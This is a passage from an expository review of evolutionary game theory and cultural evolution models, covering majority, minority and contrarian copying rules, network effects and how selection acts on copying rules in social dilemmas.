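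The proof works by swapping the names of the two strategies on the black squares of the chessboard and leaving the white squares unchanged. This reverses whether each pair of neighbours counts as alike or different, so a player who avoids her neighbours' majority under the old names joins it under the new ones. The two processes therefore take the same number of steps and succeed equally often. Jones and colleagues also simulated both on 1,000 networks and found no difference in how often or how quickly players reached their goal.

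Minority switching on a grid therefore also produces clusters, but they are patches of one chessboard pattern and patches of its reverse, rather than the patches of cooperators and patches of defectors that majority copying produces. The borders between patches behave in the same way under both rules. The difference matters greatly for cooperation because every cooperator in a chessboard pattern has four defecting neighbours. In the donation game above, she loses 8 and each defector gains 16. Players who copied success would abandon cooperation at once, so the pattern can survive only if few players pay attention to payoffs.

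### Long and short paths

Any two players on a star network are at most two links apart, while players on opposite sides of a long ring are many links apart. In *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025) studied how this distance, measured by the average path length, affects populations made up only of coordinators or only of anti-coordinators. Most of their simulated networks had 30 players with an average of four links each, and a random player reconsidered her choice at each step.

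Anti-coordinators had more states of rest on networks with longer paths, and they needed fewer switches to reach one. Coordinators took longer to settle as paths grew longer. Xia and colleagues explain the difference with a row of five players who all use the same strategy. If the second and fourth anti-coordinators switch, each player differs from their neighbours in the row and has no reason to switch again. Among coordinators, agreement has to spread from one player to the next, and some players switch back and forth before it reaches everyone.

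Networks with short paths usually have hubs, and hubs leave anti-coordinators few ways to settle, because everyone linked to a hub has to adjust to it. In the states that simulated populations reached most often on networks with pronounced hubs, the hubs shared one strategy and the other players used the opposite one, much as on the star. A chain of 50 players, which has no hubs, has 1,221,537 states of rest if each player uses a given strategy only when fewer than 37% of her neighbours do. Coordinators with the same threshold have only two states of rest on that chain, in which everybody uses the same strategy.

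The pattern has exceptions. In the table above, the fully connected group has the shortest paths but settles faster than the star. Xia and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold on highly regular networks. In 20 real networks of 16 to 39 members, including school friends, company directors and bison, they found that the correlation between path length and settling time was 0.87 for coordinators but only −0.48 for anti-coordinators. Path length therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in settling time for coordinators, but less than a quarter for anti-coordinators.

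A state of rest that is reached quickly is not necessarily robust. Xia and colleagues tested robustness by adding one random link to a population at rest and counting how many players had changed strategy once it settled again. They compared networks with different amounts of clustering and different hubs, but did not directly relate robustness to path length. In most cases, more anti-coordinators than coordinators changed. Coordinators often rest in complete agreement, and a new link then gives neither of the players it connects a reason to change strategy.

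Networks with strong hubs were generally more robust. On the star, a new link between two leaves changes nothing, because each leaf still differs from the hub, which is one of her two neighbours. On a ring where pairs of cooperators alternate with single defectors, a new link between cooperators from different pairs gives each of them two cooperators among her three neighbours. One of them then switches to defection, even though nobody's payoffs have changed.

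### Adding payoffs

No player in these populations takes account of the cost of cooperating. In *Dissimilarity-driven behavior and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, Fang, Benko and colleagues (2019) put players who seek to differ on the same grid as players who copy success. Each of the 40,000 players took part in five overlapping groups, as in the public goods game that Javarone and colleagues studied. Half cooperated at the start. The success copiers compared their total payoff with that of a random neighbour, using the pairwise rule described earlier with β = 2.

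The other players followed a noisy version of the local minority rule. Each switched strategy with 98% probability if all four neighbours shared her strategy, 88% if three did, 50% if two did, 12% if one did and 2% if none did. Fang and colleagues tested four conditions for applying the rule, each at several values of the synergy factor r.

| When minority players apply the rule | Effect at r = 2 and r = 3 | Effect at r = 5 |
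|---|---|---|
| Always | cooperation rises from zero towards one-half | cooperation falls towards one-half |
| Only when they earn more than their neighbours | cooperation rises, up to 100% | cooperation falls |
| Only when they earn less than their neighbours | cooperation disappears more slowly | cooperation falls |
| Only when they earn the same as the chosen neighbour | cooperation rises from zero towards one-half | cooperation falls towards one-half |

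Unconditional minority players pull the population towards equal numbers of cooperators and defectors because their rule treats the two strategies alike. If everyone follows this rule, payoffs have no influence, so neither strategy has an advantage at any synergy factor. If only some do, the share of cooperators lies between one-half and the share that success copying alone would produce. Where success copying alone would eliminate cooperators, as it does on this grid below a synergy factor of about 3.74, minority players can only raise cooperation, but they reduce it where most players already cooperate. Minority copying also could not hold cooperators above one-half in the well-mixed donation game.

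Players who applied the rule only when they earned the same as a neighbour had a similar effect. This is probably because equal payoffs are most common inside uniform patches, which is where the minority rule makes players switch.

The second condition in the table removes the limit of one-half. At r = 2.6, no cooperators survived when everyone copied success. When 60% of players switched to the minority strategy only if they earned more than their neighbours, 70% of the population cooperated. When all players followed this rule, everyone cooperated. A player's average earnings over her five groups were therefore 0, 5.6 and 8 in the three cases. If all players had followed the unconditional rule, the average would have been about 4.

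The condition favours cooperators because most of the players who meet it are defectors. Contributing lowers a player's payoff by 1 − r/5 in each of her five groups, or 5 − r in total, so at r = 2.6 a defector earns 2.4 more than a cooperator with the same neighbours. He is therefore more likely to be ahead of his neighbours, and if most of them also defect, he switches to cooperation. A cooperator among cooperators would usually defect under the unconditional rule, but under the conditional rule she must first be ahead of her neighbours, and members of a uniform cluster earn about the same.

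Fang and colleagues' counts of switches are consistent with this explanation. At r = 3, when everyone followed the conditional rule, nearly all the early changes that the rule allowed were from defection to cooperation, and such changes remained much more common than the reverse. Cooperators formed compact clusters, and the last defector disappeared within 600 rounds. Full cooperation then lasted because everyone earned the same.

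Like the second condition, the third replaces success copying with minority switching, but only for players who are behind, and these are more often cooperators. Cooperation still died out at low synergy factors, so weaker success copying cannot explain the gains under the second condition. Those gains must come from which players are allowed to switch.

These gains depend on defectors who are doing better than their neighbours giving up that advantage in order to be different, which is the opposite of what they would do if they copied success. Fang and colleagues motivate their model with research on mavericks, on consumers who seek variety and on people who influence groups from a minority position. That research suggests that some people like to stand out, but not that they do so mainly when they are ahead. In a social dilemma, the conditional rule resembles generosity by the better-off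 as much as a preference for being different.

The advantage of the conditional rule also shrinks as r rises and the net cost of cooperating falls. At r = 4, a small share of players following the rule helped cooperation at first and harmed it later, while a large share helped throughout. At r = 5, any share harmed cooperation. Contributing then has no net cost, and success copying alone leads to a high level of cooperation on the grid. The defectors' payoff advantage of 5 − r is now zero, so earning more than others depends mostly on having cooperative neighbours. A cooperator with such neighbours can meet the rule's condition as easily as a defector in the same place, and she then defects with a probability of 98% if all her neighbours cooperate.

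Small clusters of defectors therefore kept forming even when everyone followed the conditional rule. When fewer than half of the players followed it, they prevented cooperators from forming large clusters. At r = 5, unconditional minority players did harm because they stopped cooperating whenever most of their neighbours cooperated, which was the case almost everywhere.

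## Populations that mix the copying rules

When players on a network move one at a time, a population of only coordinators or only anti-coordinators eventually stops changing, but a mixed population may not, even if it has only two members. Suppose a coordinator and an anti-coordinator are each other's only neighbours, and both cooperate. The anti-coordinator wants to differ, so she defects. The coordinator wants to match her, so he defects too. She then returns to cooperating and he follows, so after four switches both are back where they started.

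Anti-coordinators among themselves settle because each switch lowers the number of links between players using the same strategy. In the mixed pair, the anti-coordinator's switches lower that number from one to zero, and the coordinator's raise it back to one. No other quantity can fall with every switch either, because after four switches both players are using their original strategies and the quantity must be back at its original value.

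Mixed networks can still settle if coordinators have enough links to one another. Suppose the coordinator has two more neighbours, who are also coordinators and are linked to each other. Once all three coordinators cooperate, two of his three neighbours are cooperating whatever the anti-coordinator does, so he keeps cooperating too. She then defects, and nobody has a reason to switch again.

### The average bias

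Majority and minority copiers in a large, well-mixed population do not chase each other like this if each learner has three role models. Suppose a share a of learners are minority copiers with a negative conformity coefficient D_a, and the rest are majority copiers with a positive coefficient D_c. All of them observe random members of the previous generation. The coefficient only multiplies the other terms in Boyd and Richerson's equation, so adding up the two kinds of learner gives

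p′ = p + D̄·p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where D̄ = (1 − a)D_c + a·D_a.

The population changes exactly as if everyone had the average coefficient D̄. If the average is positive, the more common behaviour takes over, and if it is negative, the population moves to an even split. The outcome tips from one to the other when the share of minority copiers is

a = D_c/(D_c + |D_a|).

For the strongest possible biases, D_c = 1 and D_a = −2, the tipping share is one-third. If the majority copiers have a weaker bias, D_c = 0.5, it falls to one-fifth. The same holds for more than two behaviours, since Denton and colleagues' equation for three role models also has a single coefficient.

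Suppose 60% of the population cooperates and 20% of learners are minority copiers of the strongest kind. Then D̄ is 0.4, and everyone eventually cooperates, including the minority copiers. If 40% of learners are minority copiers instead, D̄ is −0.2 and cooperation falls to 50%.

One-third also appears in Mobilia and Redner's *Majority versus minority dynamics*, which models discussion groups. Three people meet, and all adopt either the majority's behaviour or that of the odd one out. Two people change if the minority prevails but only one if the majority does, so the effects cancel when the minority prevails half as often as the majority, or a third of the time.

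Chance also plays a role in their model when the population is finite. If the minority prevails less than a third of the time, a large population quickly becomes uniform, and the initial majority almost always wins. If the minority prevails more often, the population stays near an even split for a time that grows exponentially with its size. When it does become uniform, either behaviour is about equally likely to win, almost regardless of the starting point.

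Averaging the coefficients works here because both kinds of learner are present in every generation. If two-thirds of the learners in each generation have a coefficient of 0.99 and one-third have −1.5, any initial majority takes over. Averaging failed when everyone in a generation shared the same coefficient, 0.99 in two-thirds of generations and −1.5 in the rest, because an even split was then stable.

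With five role models, mixing the rules can produce a new outcome. Suppose three-quarters of learners always join the majority they see, and a quarter take the minority option whenever their sample is mixed. On average, learners follow the majority 75% of the time, whether it is three to two or four to one. This is more than the 60% share of a three-to-two majority but less than the 80% share of a four-to-one majority, so slight majorities grow and large ones shrink. A population that starts with more than half cooperators settles at 83% cooperators. A majority persists without taking over when between 20% and 28% of learners are minority copiers of this kind. With fewer, the initial majority takes over, and with somewhat more, the population becomes evenly split.

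### Contrarians

Even a minority copier defects when all three of her role models do. Galam, in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect*, studied people who would cooperate in that situation. In his model, the population repeatedly forms random groups of three, and all members of a group adopt its majority behaviour. A share a of people, the contrarians, then switch to the opposite, even if the group was unanimous from the start. The share of cooperators changes according to

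p′ = (1 − a)(3p² − 2p³) + a(1 − 3p² + 2p³).

Majorities disappear once contrarians make up more than one-sixth of the population, compared with one-third for the strongest minority copiers. To see why, suppose the population is almost evenly split, with 51% cooperating. A majority copier of the strongest kind then cooperates with probability 51.5%. A minority copier of the strongest kind cooperates with probability 50%, because she follows unanimous samples and opposes mixed ones, and the two effects cancel. A contrarian opposes both kinds of sample and cooperates with probability 48.5%. Bringing the average down from 51.5% to 51% therefore requires one in three people to be minority copiers, but only one in six to be contrarians.

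The next table shows where a population ends up if 60% cooperate at the start and everyone else is a majority copier of the strongest kind.

| Share of minority copiers or contrarians | Final cooperation with minority copiers | Final cooperation with contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 94% |
| 10% | 100% | 85% |
| 15% | 100% | 69% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |

Contrarians can also bring back cooperation after it has disappeared. If everyone initially defects and 10% of the population are contrarians, cooperation rises to 15% and stays there. With 20% contrarians, it rises to 50%. Contrarians reduce cooperation by just as much when everyone initially cooperates.

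The share of contrarians needed to remove the majority rises with group size and approaches one-half. Galam's formula gives a threshold of 23% for groups of five (the paper prints 33%) and 30% for groups of nine. The gap between contrarians and minority copiers narrows as groups grow, because few large samples are unanimous when the population is close to evenly split.

Galam (2026) points out in *Contrarian Majority Dynamics* that the equation is the same whether some people are always contrarians or everyone is a contrarian some of the time. It is also the same whether whole groups change at once or one person changes at a time. The equation is exact because people regroup at random before every update, so it may not hold for people who keep the same neighbours.

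The share of cooperators can stay steady while many people switch behaviour. With 20% contrarians and an even split, about 35% of people switch in each round. The 2026 paper shows that when whole groups change together, these changes also tend to run in one direction. For example, a group might go from one cooperator to none, then to two, then back to one, or it might go through the same states in reverse. With 10% contrarians, the first order is 81 times as likely as the reverse.

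Galam concludes that no energy function can describe such a population, because a physical system in equilibrium would go around the loop equally often in both directions. For a similar reason, no quantity can fall steadily while the coordinator and the anti-coordinator chase each other. If only one member of the group changes at a time, the two directions are equally likely, but Galam argues on other grounds that this version is not in equilibrium either.

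Rare acts of opposition can overturn a norm in a small population. *Spontaneous reorientations in a model of opinion dynamics with anticonformists* (Kondrat and Sznajd-Weron, 2010) simulated a ring of 100 people in which two neighbours who agree convert the people on either side of them. Someone who already agrees with the pair turns against them with a small probability. When this probability was 0.3%, the ring spent most of its time in complete agreement but occasionally flipped from one opinion to the other. Flips were most frequent at 3% to 4%, and above that range complete agreement became rare.

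Flips are most frequent at a probability roughly inversely proportional to population size, so a ring of 1,000 would flip most often at about 0.3% to 0.4%. If the two opinions are replaced by cooperating and defecting, this kind of opposition ends a norm of defection as readily as a norm of cooperation.

### Players with thresholds

Suppose a large, well-mixed population consists of coordinators with the stag hunt's threshold of three-quarters and anti-coordinators with the snowdrift game's threshold of two-thirds.

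If 20% of the population are anti-coordinators, there are two stable outcomes. In one, all the coordinators defect and all the anti-coordinators cooperate, so 20% of the population cooperates. In the other, all the coordinators cooperate and all the anti-coordinators defect, so 80% cooperates. The population could also rest at exactly 75% cooperation, with most but not all of the coordinators cooperating, but one more cooperator would lead the remaining coordinators to cooperate, and one fewer would lead the others to defect. If 80% are anti-coordinators, the share of cooperators always settles at two-thirds, because anti-coordinators start to defect above that level and go back to cooperating below it.

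The model by Aghaeeyan and Ramazi includes imitators, who copy the highest earners, as well as coordinators and anti-coordinators. An equilibrium is stable if everyone of the same type makes the same choice, or if the share of cooperators equals the threshold of a type of anti-coordinator. An equilibrium at a coordinator's threshold is unstable and acts as a tipping point. Imitators usually all make the same choice, but they can split where the best-paid cooperator and the best-paid defector earn the same. This split is stable if the best-paid cooperator earns more when the share of cooperators is slightly lower, and the best-paid defector earns more when it is slightly higher. These results assume that thresholds and the sizes of the types do not coincide exactly.

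In smaller populations, it matters that the number of cooperators must be a whole number. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (Le, Rajaee and Ramazi, 2022) gives an example of 75 people in which the number of cooperators can settle at 24, 30, 36 or 46. In another example, 69 people all defect at first, and the outcome depends on the order in which they move. The number of cooperators may stop at 23, just short of the 23.5 at which a group of coordinators would start cooperating, or it may pass that threshold and then alternate between 26 and 27 for ever.

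The alternation occurs because one type of anti-coordinator has a threshold of 26.8 people. With 26 cooperators, these anti-coordinators want to cooperate, and with 27 they want to defect. Some of the highest earners have the same payoffs as these anti-coordinators, so the imitators' preference changes at the same point. A third population, with 68 people, has no equilibrium, and its number of cooperators keeps moving between 25 and 32.

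### Why the fluctuations shrink

Each switch in a population of N people changes the share of cooperators by 1/N. Going one person past a threshold therefore overshoots it by more than 1% of a population of 69, but by only 0.01% of a population of 10,000. This alone does not prove that the fluctuations disappear in large populations, because many people might switch in the same direction before anyone switches back.

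Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026) proved that lasting fluctuations in the share of cooperators disappear in a well-mixed population as it grows. They first showed that the next state depends only on the present one and on who happens to move, and that a large population closely follows a smooth path over any fixed period. They then showed that this path always leads to an equilibrium. Apart from some special starting points, the path's direction depends only on the current share of cooperators. The share therefore cannot cycle, because it would have to pass the same value in both directions.

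Known results about random processes complete the proof. As the population grows, the proportion of time it spends near its equilibria approaches one, and the size of the fluctuations in the share of cooperators approaches zero, although individuals may keep switching strategies.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023), illustrates this without imitators. They simulated populations of between 30 and 3,840 people, in which 40% were anti-coordinators with a threshold of 88.5% and the rest were coordinators of five types. As the population grew, the highest and lowest shares reached in the simulations drew closer and eventually merged. With these thresholds, the only equilibrium of a very large population is at 88.5%.

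The 2026 paper's main example is a vaccination campaign. People can sign up for a free flu shot, cancel and sign up again. They reconsider one at a time, when they receive a reminder. Coordinators follow a social norm, anti-coordinators rely on others being vaccinated, and imitators copy whoever is doing best.

| Type | Share of population | When they sign up | Position at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
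| Anti-coordinators, high threshold | 11% | enrolment is at most 60.5% | all enrolled |
| Anti-coordinators, middle threshold | 5% | enrolment is at most 31.8% | all enrolled |
| Anti-coordinators, low threshold | 3% | enrolment is at most 28.6% | few or none enrolled |
| Coordinators | 12% | enrolment is at least 28.1% | all enrolled |
| Imitators | 69% | the highest earners are enrolled | few or none enrolled |

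Enrolment settles at about 28.6%. The coordinators and the anti-coordinators with the two higher thresholds make up 28%, and the remaining 0.6% comes from imitators and low-threshold anti-coordinators. Near this level, the highest earners are people with the same payoffs as the low-threshold anti-coordinators. The imitators therefore behave much like those anti-coordinators, signing up when enrolment is below 28.6% and cancelling when it is above.

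Enrolment in a town of 100 people cannot settle there. With 28 people enrolled, the coordinators want to cancel because their threshold is 28.1, but with 29 enrolled, the imitators want to cancel. Enrolment can fall well below 28, because if none of the highest earners is still enrolled, the imitators stay out while coordinators keep leaving. In a town of 200, the two thresholds are just above 56 and just above 57. With 57 people enrolled, the coordinators are content, and enrolment can alternate between 57 and 58. In simulations of 100, 200 and 400 people, the fluctuations shrank with each increase in size.

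Aghaeeyan and Ramazi infer that large swings in real enrolment probably come from outside causes, such as outbreaks, policy changes or supply problems, and not from social learning alone. This inference depends on their model's assumptions that people interact with the whole population, know its exact mix and change their choices one at a time, and that payoffs change linearly with enrolment. If everyone instead learns at the same time, strong minority copying can cause cycles and chaos even in an infinite population.

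The work discussed in this section leaves networks to future research. A network could, for example, consist of 1,000 separate pairs, each with a coordinator, who switches to match its partner, and an anti-coordinator, who switches to differ. If players move in random order, the pairs soon fall out of sync and about half of all players cooperate at any time, but the players in every pair keep switching. A stable share of cooperators in a large network is therefore not evidence that its members have settled on a choice.

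### Leaving an outdated norm

On networks, people who oppose their neighbours can influence which norm prevails. Mittal, Constantino and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, simulated people who choose between options A and B. The advantage of A for each person is

own preference for A + w × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B).

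The weight w is positive for conformists and negative for anticonformists. Anticonformists become less likely to choose an option as more neighbours adopt it, so they resemble anti-coordinators more than minority copiers. They also have their own preferences.

Take a conformist with a weight of 1 who prefers B to A by 10 points. With 20 neighbours, she still chooses A if more than 15 of them do. A hub with 200 neighbours and the same weight and preference chooses A if more than 105 do. If A is the old norm, the hub therefore keeps to it until nearly half of her neighbours have switched to B, whereas the other conformist switches once about a quarter of hers have. Conformist hubs hold an old norm in place, which helps to explain why it matters whether hubs are conformists.

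One set of simulations placed 2,000 people on a scale-free network, where half preferred option A and half preferred option B. With few anticonformists and strong pressure to conform, nearly everyone kept using whichever option was more common at the start. With enough anticonformists, people began to choose what they preferred. When the anticonformists were the network's hubs, this took about a fifth as many of them as when they were placed at random.

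In another set, everyone's preference moved gradually from A to B. A population with strong conformity could keep using A long after everyone preferred B. Anticonformists switched first, which reduced the pressure on their neighbours to stick with A, and the conformists followed. The change came sooner if there were more anticonformists or they had more links. But anticonformists also turn against a new norm once it is common, so beyond a certain share, adding more of them left the population less satisfied.

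When preferences went back and forth, anticonformists switched before the other option had become better. This lowered their payoffs but raised those of the conformists, whose choices kept up with the changes better. People who followed only their own preferences switched too late to have the same effect, and a population needed about twice as many of them. Mittal and colleagues also warn that anticonformists would lose their influence if conformists could recognise and ignore them.

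In a simple well-mixed version of the model, anticonformists reduce the preference for B needed to move a population away from A. The strength of this preference, d, is measured as a fraction of the pull that a unanimous group exerts. That pull is assumed to be equally strong for conformists and anticonformists but in opposite directions. If everyone is a conformist, the population leaves A only when d exceeds 1. If a share a are anticonformists, they already use B, and the conformists follow when d exceeds 1 − 2a. With 15% anticonformists, the threshold is therefore 0.7.

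Mittal and colleagues take no position on whether the norm being abandoned is a good one, but the question matters a great deal for cooperation. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the donation game, so anticonformists help people to leave a norm of cooperation that depends on conformity. If d is 0.5 in favour of defecting, conformists cooperate only while more than 75% of the population does, so the norm collapses once anticonformists make up more than a quarter of the population.

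A norm of defection in the same game is much harder to overturn. Anticonformists cooperate only while fewer than 25% of the population does, so they cannot raise cooperation above that level, and conformists start cooperating only when more than 75% of the population does.

Anticonformists can help end a norm of defection if something else, such as a reward for cooperating or a fine for defecting, makes cooperation the better choice for each person. If d is 0.5 in favour of cooperating, a norm of defection collapses once more than a quarter of the population are anticonformists. Without anticonformists, the reward or fine would have to outweigh the full pull of a unanimous group.

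## Which copying rule selection favours

The models so far fix how many people use each copying rule. But when people inherit their rule or learn it from others, a rule can become common only if the people who use it do better than the rest. The usual explanation for majority copying is that the majority is often right, which has nothing to do with cooperation.

### Why the majority is often right

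Suppose one of two crops suits the local soil, and each of three role models has chosen the right one with probability 0.6. A learner who copies one of them at random is right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. A learner who follows the majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to 0.683 with five role models and 0.733 with nine.

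The gain depends on the role models making their mistakes independently. If two of the three learned from the same teacher and always plant the same crop, they form the majority whatever the third does, so copying the majority is right only 60% of the time.

The advantage of copying the majority also depends on each role model being right more often than not. If each of three role models is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, while a learner who follows unanimous samples and otherwise copies the odd one out is right with probability 0.496.

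Both cases follow from Boyd and Richerson's equation. If a share p of the population has the useful behaviour, a learner with three role models and a conformity coefficient D acquires it with probability

p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Selection favours majority copying over proportional copying when p, the frequency of the useful behaviour when people learn, is above one-half. When p is below one-half, selection favours minority copying over proportional copying.

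### Majority copying in a changing environment

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, simulated large subpopulations, each living in one of two environments where different behaviours worked best. People followed their own experience if it gave clear enough evidence, and otherwise copied from three members of the previous generation. Some then moved to another subpopulation, and people whose behaviour did not suit their environment were less likely to survive.

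Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations of 300,000 generations, varying the rate of environmental change, the migration rate, the accuracy of people's own learning and the number of subpopulations. In the simulations, genes determined how much people relied on others and how strongly they copied the majority (D, between 0 and 1). Each trait had 20 possible values, giving 400 genotypes. At the start, 99.99% of people had the genotype for learning only from experience.

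Strong majority copying evolved under most conditions. With 2% migration and 84% accuracy for people who learned only from experience, D rose to just below 1 when the environment's chance of changing each generation was between 2% and 20%. It stayed above 0.8 until that chance reached about 40%. Reliance on others fell much sooner. It made up 67% of learning when the chance of change was 2%, but only 20% when the chance was 30%.

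The anthropologist John Tooby objected that majority copying should do harm in a changing environment. Just after a change, the newly useful behaviour is rare, so majority copiers avoid it. The simulations suggest that this phase is short. Suppose two-thirds of learning is majority copying of the strongest kind, and people who learn for themselves are always right. If nobody has the new behaviour when the environment changes, a third of people have it after one generation, half after two and two-thirds after three. With a 2% chance of change in each generation, the environment stays the same for 50 generations on average, and majority copying helps in most of them.

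Without migration, almost everyone already behaved correctly, so it mattered little whom a learner copied, and D did not stay near its maximum. Majority copying made social learning more accurate, so people came to rely on others more than in simulations where D was fixed at zero. When there was any migration, Henrich and Boyd found no case in which heavy reliance on social learning evolved without majority copying.

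These results show that majority copying can beat proportional copying, but not that it can beat minority copying, because D could not be negative.

### When minority copying wins

In *The evolution of social learning rules*, Kendal, Giraldeau and Laland (2009) let D range from −1 to 1. In their model, individual learning has a cost c_A and always yields a useful behaviour worth b. Copying has a smaller cost c_S, but copiers may copy someone who lacks the useful behaviour, and with probability e the copied behaviour is out of date.

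A few copiers among individual learners do well if the environment is stable enough, because nearly everyone they might copy has the useful behaviour. As copiers spread, fewer people discover anything, and the useful behaviour becomes rarer. If the two types coexist in a stable mixture, they must do equally well, which requires the share of copiers who benefit from what they learned to be

q = 1 − (c_A − c_S)/b.

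When half the population has the useful behaviour, every copying rule picks it up half the time, and q is (1 − e)/2. The useful behaviour therefore settles below one-half, where minority copiers have the advantage, if

e < 2(c_A − c_S)/b − 1.

This can happen only if copying saves more than half of the behaviour's benefit. Individual learning then uses up so much of that benefit that few people do it, and in a stable environment copiers need few individual learners.

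In one of the paper's examples, b is 0.2, c_A is 0.155 and c_S is 0.01, so selection favours minority copying if e is below 45%. The table shows the equilibrium for each rule when the population contains only that rule's users and individual learners.

| Copying rule | Individual learners, e = 35% | Useful behaviour, e = 35% | Individual learners, e = 55% | Useful behaviour, e = 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
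| Majority copying (D = 1) | 24% | 45% | 41% | 57% |
| Proportional copying | 20% | 42% | 46% | 61% |
| Minority copying (D = −1) | 11% | 36% | 58% | 69% |

Suppose a few minority copiers join the majority copiers when e is 35%. The useful behaviour has a share of 45%, so a majority copier acquires it with probability 0.42 and a minority copier with probability 0.47. Minority copiers spread, individual learners decline, and the useful behaviour becomes too rare for majority copiers to survive. When e is 55%, majority copiers displace minority copiers instead. Kendal and colleagues confirmed both outcomes in simulations and proposed that, in general, selection favours the copying rule that can persist with the fewest individual learners.

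The copying rule that selection favours does not necessarily make the population better off. As long as some individual learners remain, copiers and individual learners have the same average payoff, and an individual learner's payoff does not depend on which rule the copiers use. The population's average payoff rises only if copiers replace individual learners completely, which both majority and minority copiers can do when the environment rarely changes.

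Kendal and colleagues found that stable environments typically favour minority copying in their model, and changeable ones favour majority copying. They note that two 2007 studies, by Wakano and Aoki and by Nakahashi, also found stronger majority copying in less stable environments, contrary to Henrich and Boyd. In Kendal and colleagues' model, environmental change keeps more people learning for themselves, and because these learners never make mistakes, the useful behaviour stays common. In Henrich and Boyd's simulations, people could misjudge the environment, and very frequent change often left the common behaviour out of date.

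*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* describes a model in which people learn from rewards how much weight to give to what others do. In this model, a preference for the minority is common in highly variable environments, because other people's behaviour soon becomes outdated. The best rule therefore does not depend only on how fast the environment changes.

A similar reversal can occur without cultural learning. *The Evolution of Imitation Without Cultural Transmission* (Altenberg, Still and Watkins, 2021) models organisms whose adult traits shift towards or away from the average of the other young they grew up with. Selection favoured shifting away from the average while the population was still evolving towards the best value of a trait, and strong imitation once the population was close to that value.

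### Rare changes to a copying rule

Selection can also adjust a copying rule gradually. In 2020, Denton and colleagues analysed when a rare gene can spread if it changes the strength of its carriers' copying bias or the number of role models they observe. Such a gene, called a modifier, spreads or disappears because of the behaviours its carriers adopt, since it does not affect survival directly.

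For example, suppose everyone has three role models and mildly copies the minority (D = −0.5), and that a useful behaviour gives people 10% more offspring. Selection makes the behaviour more common, minority copying makes it rarer, and the two balance when about 60% of adults have it. Children who learn from random adults by minority copying then acquire the behaviour with probability 0.57, compared with 0.60 for a child with a rare gene for proportional copying. Carriers therefore have about 0.2% more offspring, so the gene spreads. A gene for majority copying would spread faster.

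A gene for observing more people can spread in the same way, but only if its carriers have a copying bias. When 60% of adults have the useful behaviour, a learner who always copies the majority acquires it with probability 0.65 from three role models and 0.68 from five. A proportional copier acquires it with probability 0.60 however many people she observes. If only 40% of adults had the useful behaviour, observing more people would make the majority copier worse off.

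### When people need different things

A common behaviour may suit most people without suiting the learner. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, simulated two groups that lived side by side but did best with different behaviours. People combined what they learned from others with their own error-prone learning. They carried markers that indicated their group with varying reliability, and a tendency to ignore role models with a different marker could evolve.

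When both groups needed the same behaviour, selection favoured conformity for everyone. When their needs differed, conformity beat copying a random role model only if people learned mainly from those with their own marker. If one group was larger, conformity worked well for its members because most of the people they observed were like them. For members of the smaller group, conformity was no better than copying at random, and both rules often led to mistakes.

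Smaldino and Pérez Velilla also let conformity compete with success copying. Success copying won when the markers were reliable, because learners could pick out successful people with the same needs. When the markers were less reliable, conformity did better because it avoided the worst mistakes, but in very diverse populations individual learning did better still.

Uncertain payoffs can also give majority copying an advantage. In simulations reported in *Meta-control of social learning strategies*, populations with majority copiers earned more when uncertainty was high, although populations with success copiers adapted best after a change when it was low.

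Conformists in the 2025 model adopt their role models' median behaviour. Conformists who instead favour clusters of common values, as in the 2026 model by Denton and colleagues, might do better or worse in a divided population.

### Copying rules that compete within a game

In a game, unlike in all these models, one person's behaviour affects how well the same behaviour works for another, so a copying rule can change the payoffs that determine whether it spreads. In Szolnoki and Chen's model on a square grid, half the players start as success copiers and half as majority copiers, and half of each kind cooperate. Players then copy both strategies and copying rules from their neighbours, and are more likely to adopt a neighbour's copying rule if that neighbour earns more.

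Two cooperators earn 1 each when they meet, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. In one snowdrift game, with T = 1.4 and S = 0.4, everyone ended up as a cooperating majority copier. Majority copiers form uniform patches of cooperators or defectors. A player inside a cooperative patch earns 4 from her four neighbours, which attracts success copiers at the edge. A player inside a patch of defectors earns nothing, so nobody has a reason to adopt her copying rule.

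Success copiers took over the grid when T or S was high. A cooperator and a defector together earn T + S, while two cooperators together earn 2. When T + S is well above 2, a mixture of success copiers with different strategies can earn more than a patch of cooperators.

In the stag hunt, cooperators who copy success and cooperators who copy the majority can protect each other from defectors. Szolnoki and Chen started one simulation (T = 0.89 and S = −0.3) with success copiers on one half of the grid and majority copiers on the other. Defectors quickly became dominant among the success copiers, then began to spread among the majority copiers. But where the two kinds of cooperator mixed, they reversed the defectors' spread and eventually took over the grid.

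Majority copiers in this alliance resist successful defectors because most of their neighbours cooperate. Success copiers help by disrupting the smooth borders that defecting majority copiers need to keep their territory. The two kinds of defector cannot form a similar alliance, because defecting success copiers gain nothing from having defecting majority copiers nearby.

The alliance did not preserve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where T is above 1 and S is below zero. From a random start, cooperators of both kinds soon died out, as cooperators did under success copying alone. In earlier simulations on a grid, a fixed share of majority copiers could protect cooperation even in the donation game. That protection may be hard to establish when majority copying has to spread by giving its users higher payoffs, because defectors can eliminate cooperators before large cooperative patches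 form.

### The informational argument in a social dilemma

A useful behaviour may be common because people who tried it did well. Defecting can become common for the same reason, but defectors do well partly at the expense of cooperators. The most common behaviour can then be one that benefits each individual but is worse for the group if everyone adopts it. If each of three role models has discovered that defecting has a higher payoff and independently defects with probability 0.6, the probability that most of them defect is 0.648. Learners who copy the majority are therefore more likely to defect than those who copy one role model at random, even though everyone is worse off when all defect.

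The equation for the probability of acquiring a behaviour also shows which copying rule does best in a well-mixed donation game. Suppose a share p of the population cooperates. All players receive the same help on average, so a copying rule affects its user's payoff only by changing how often she pays the cost c. Compared with a proportional copier, a player with three role models and coefficient D gains

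−c·D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).
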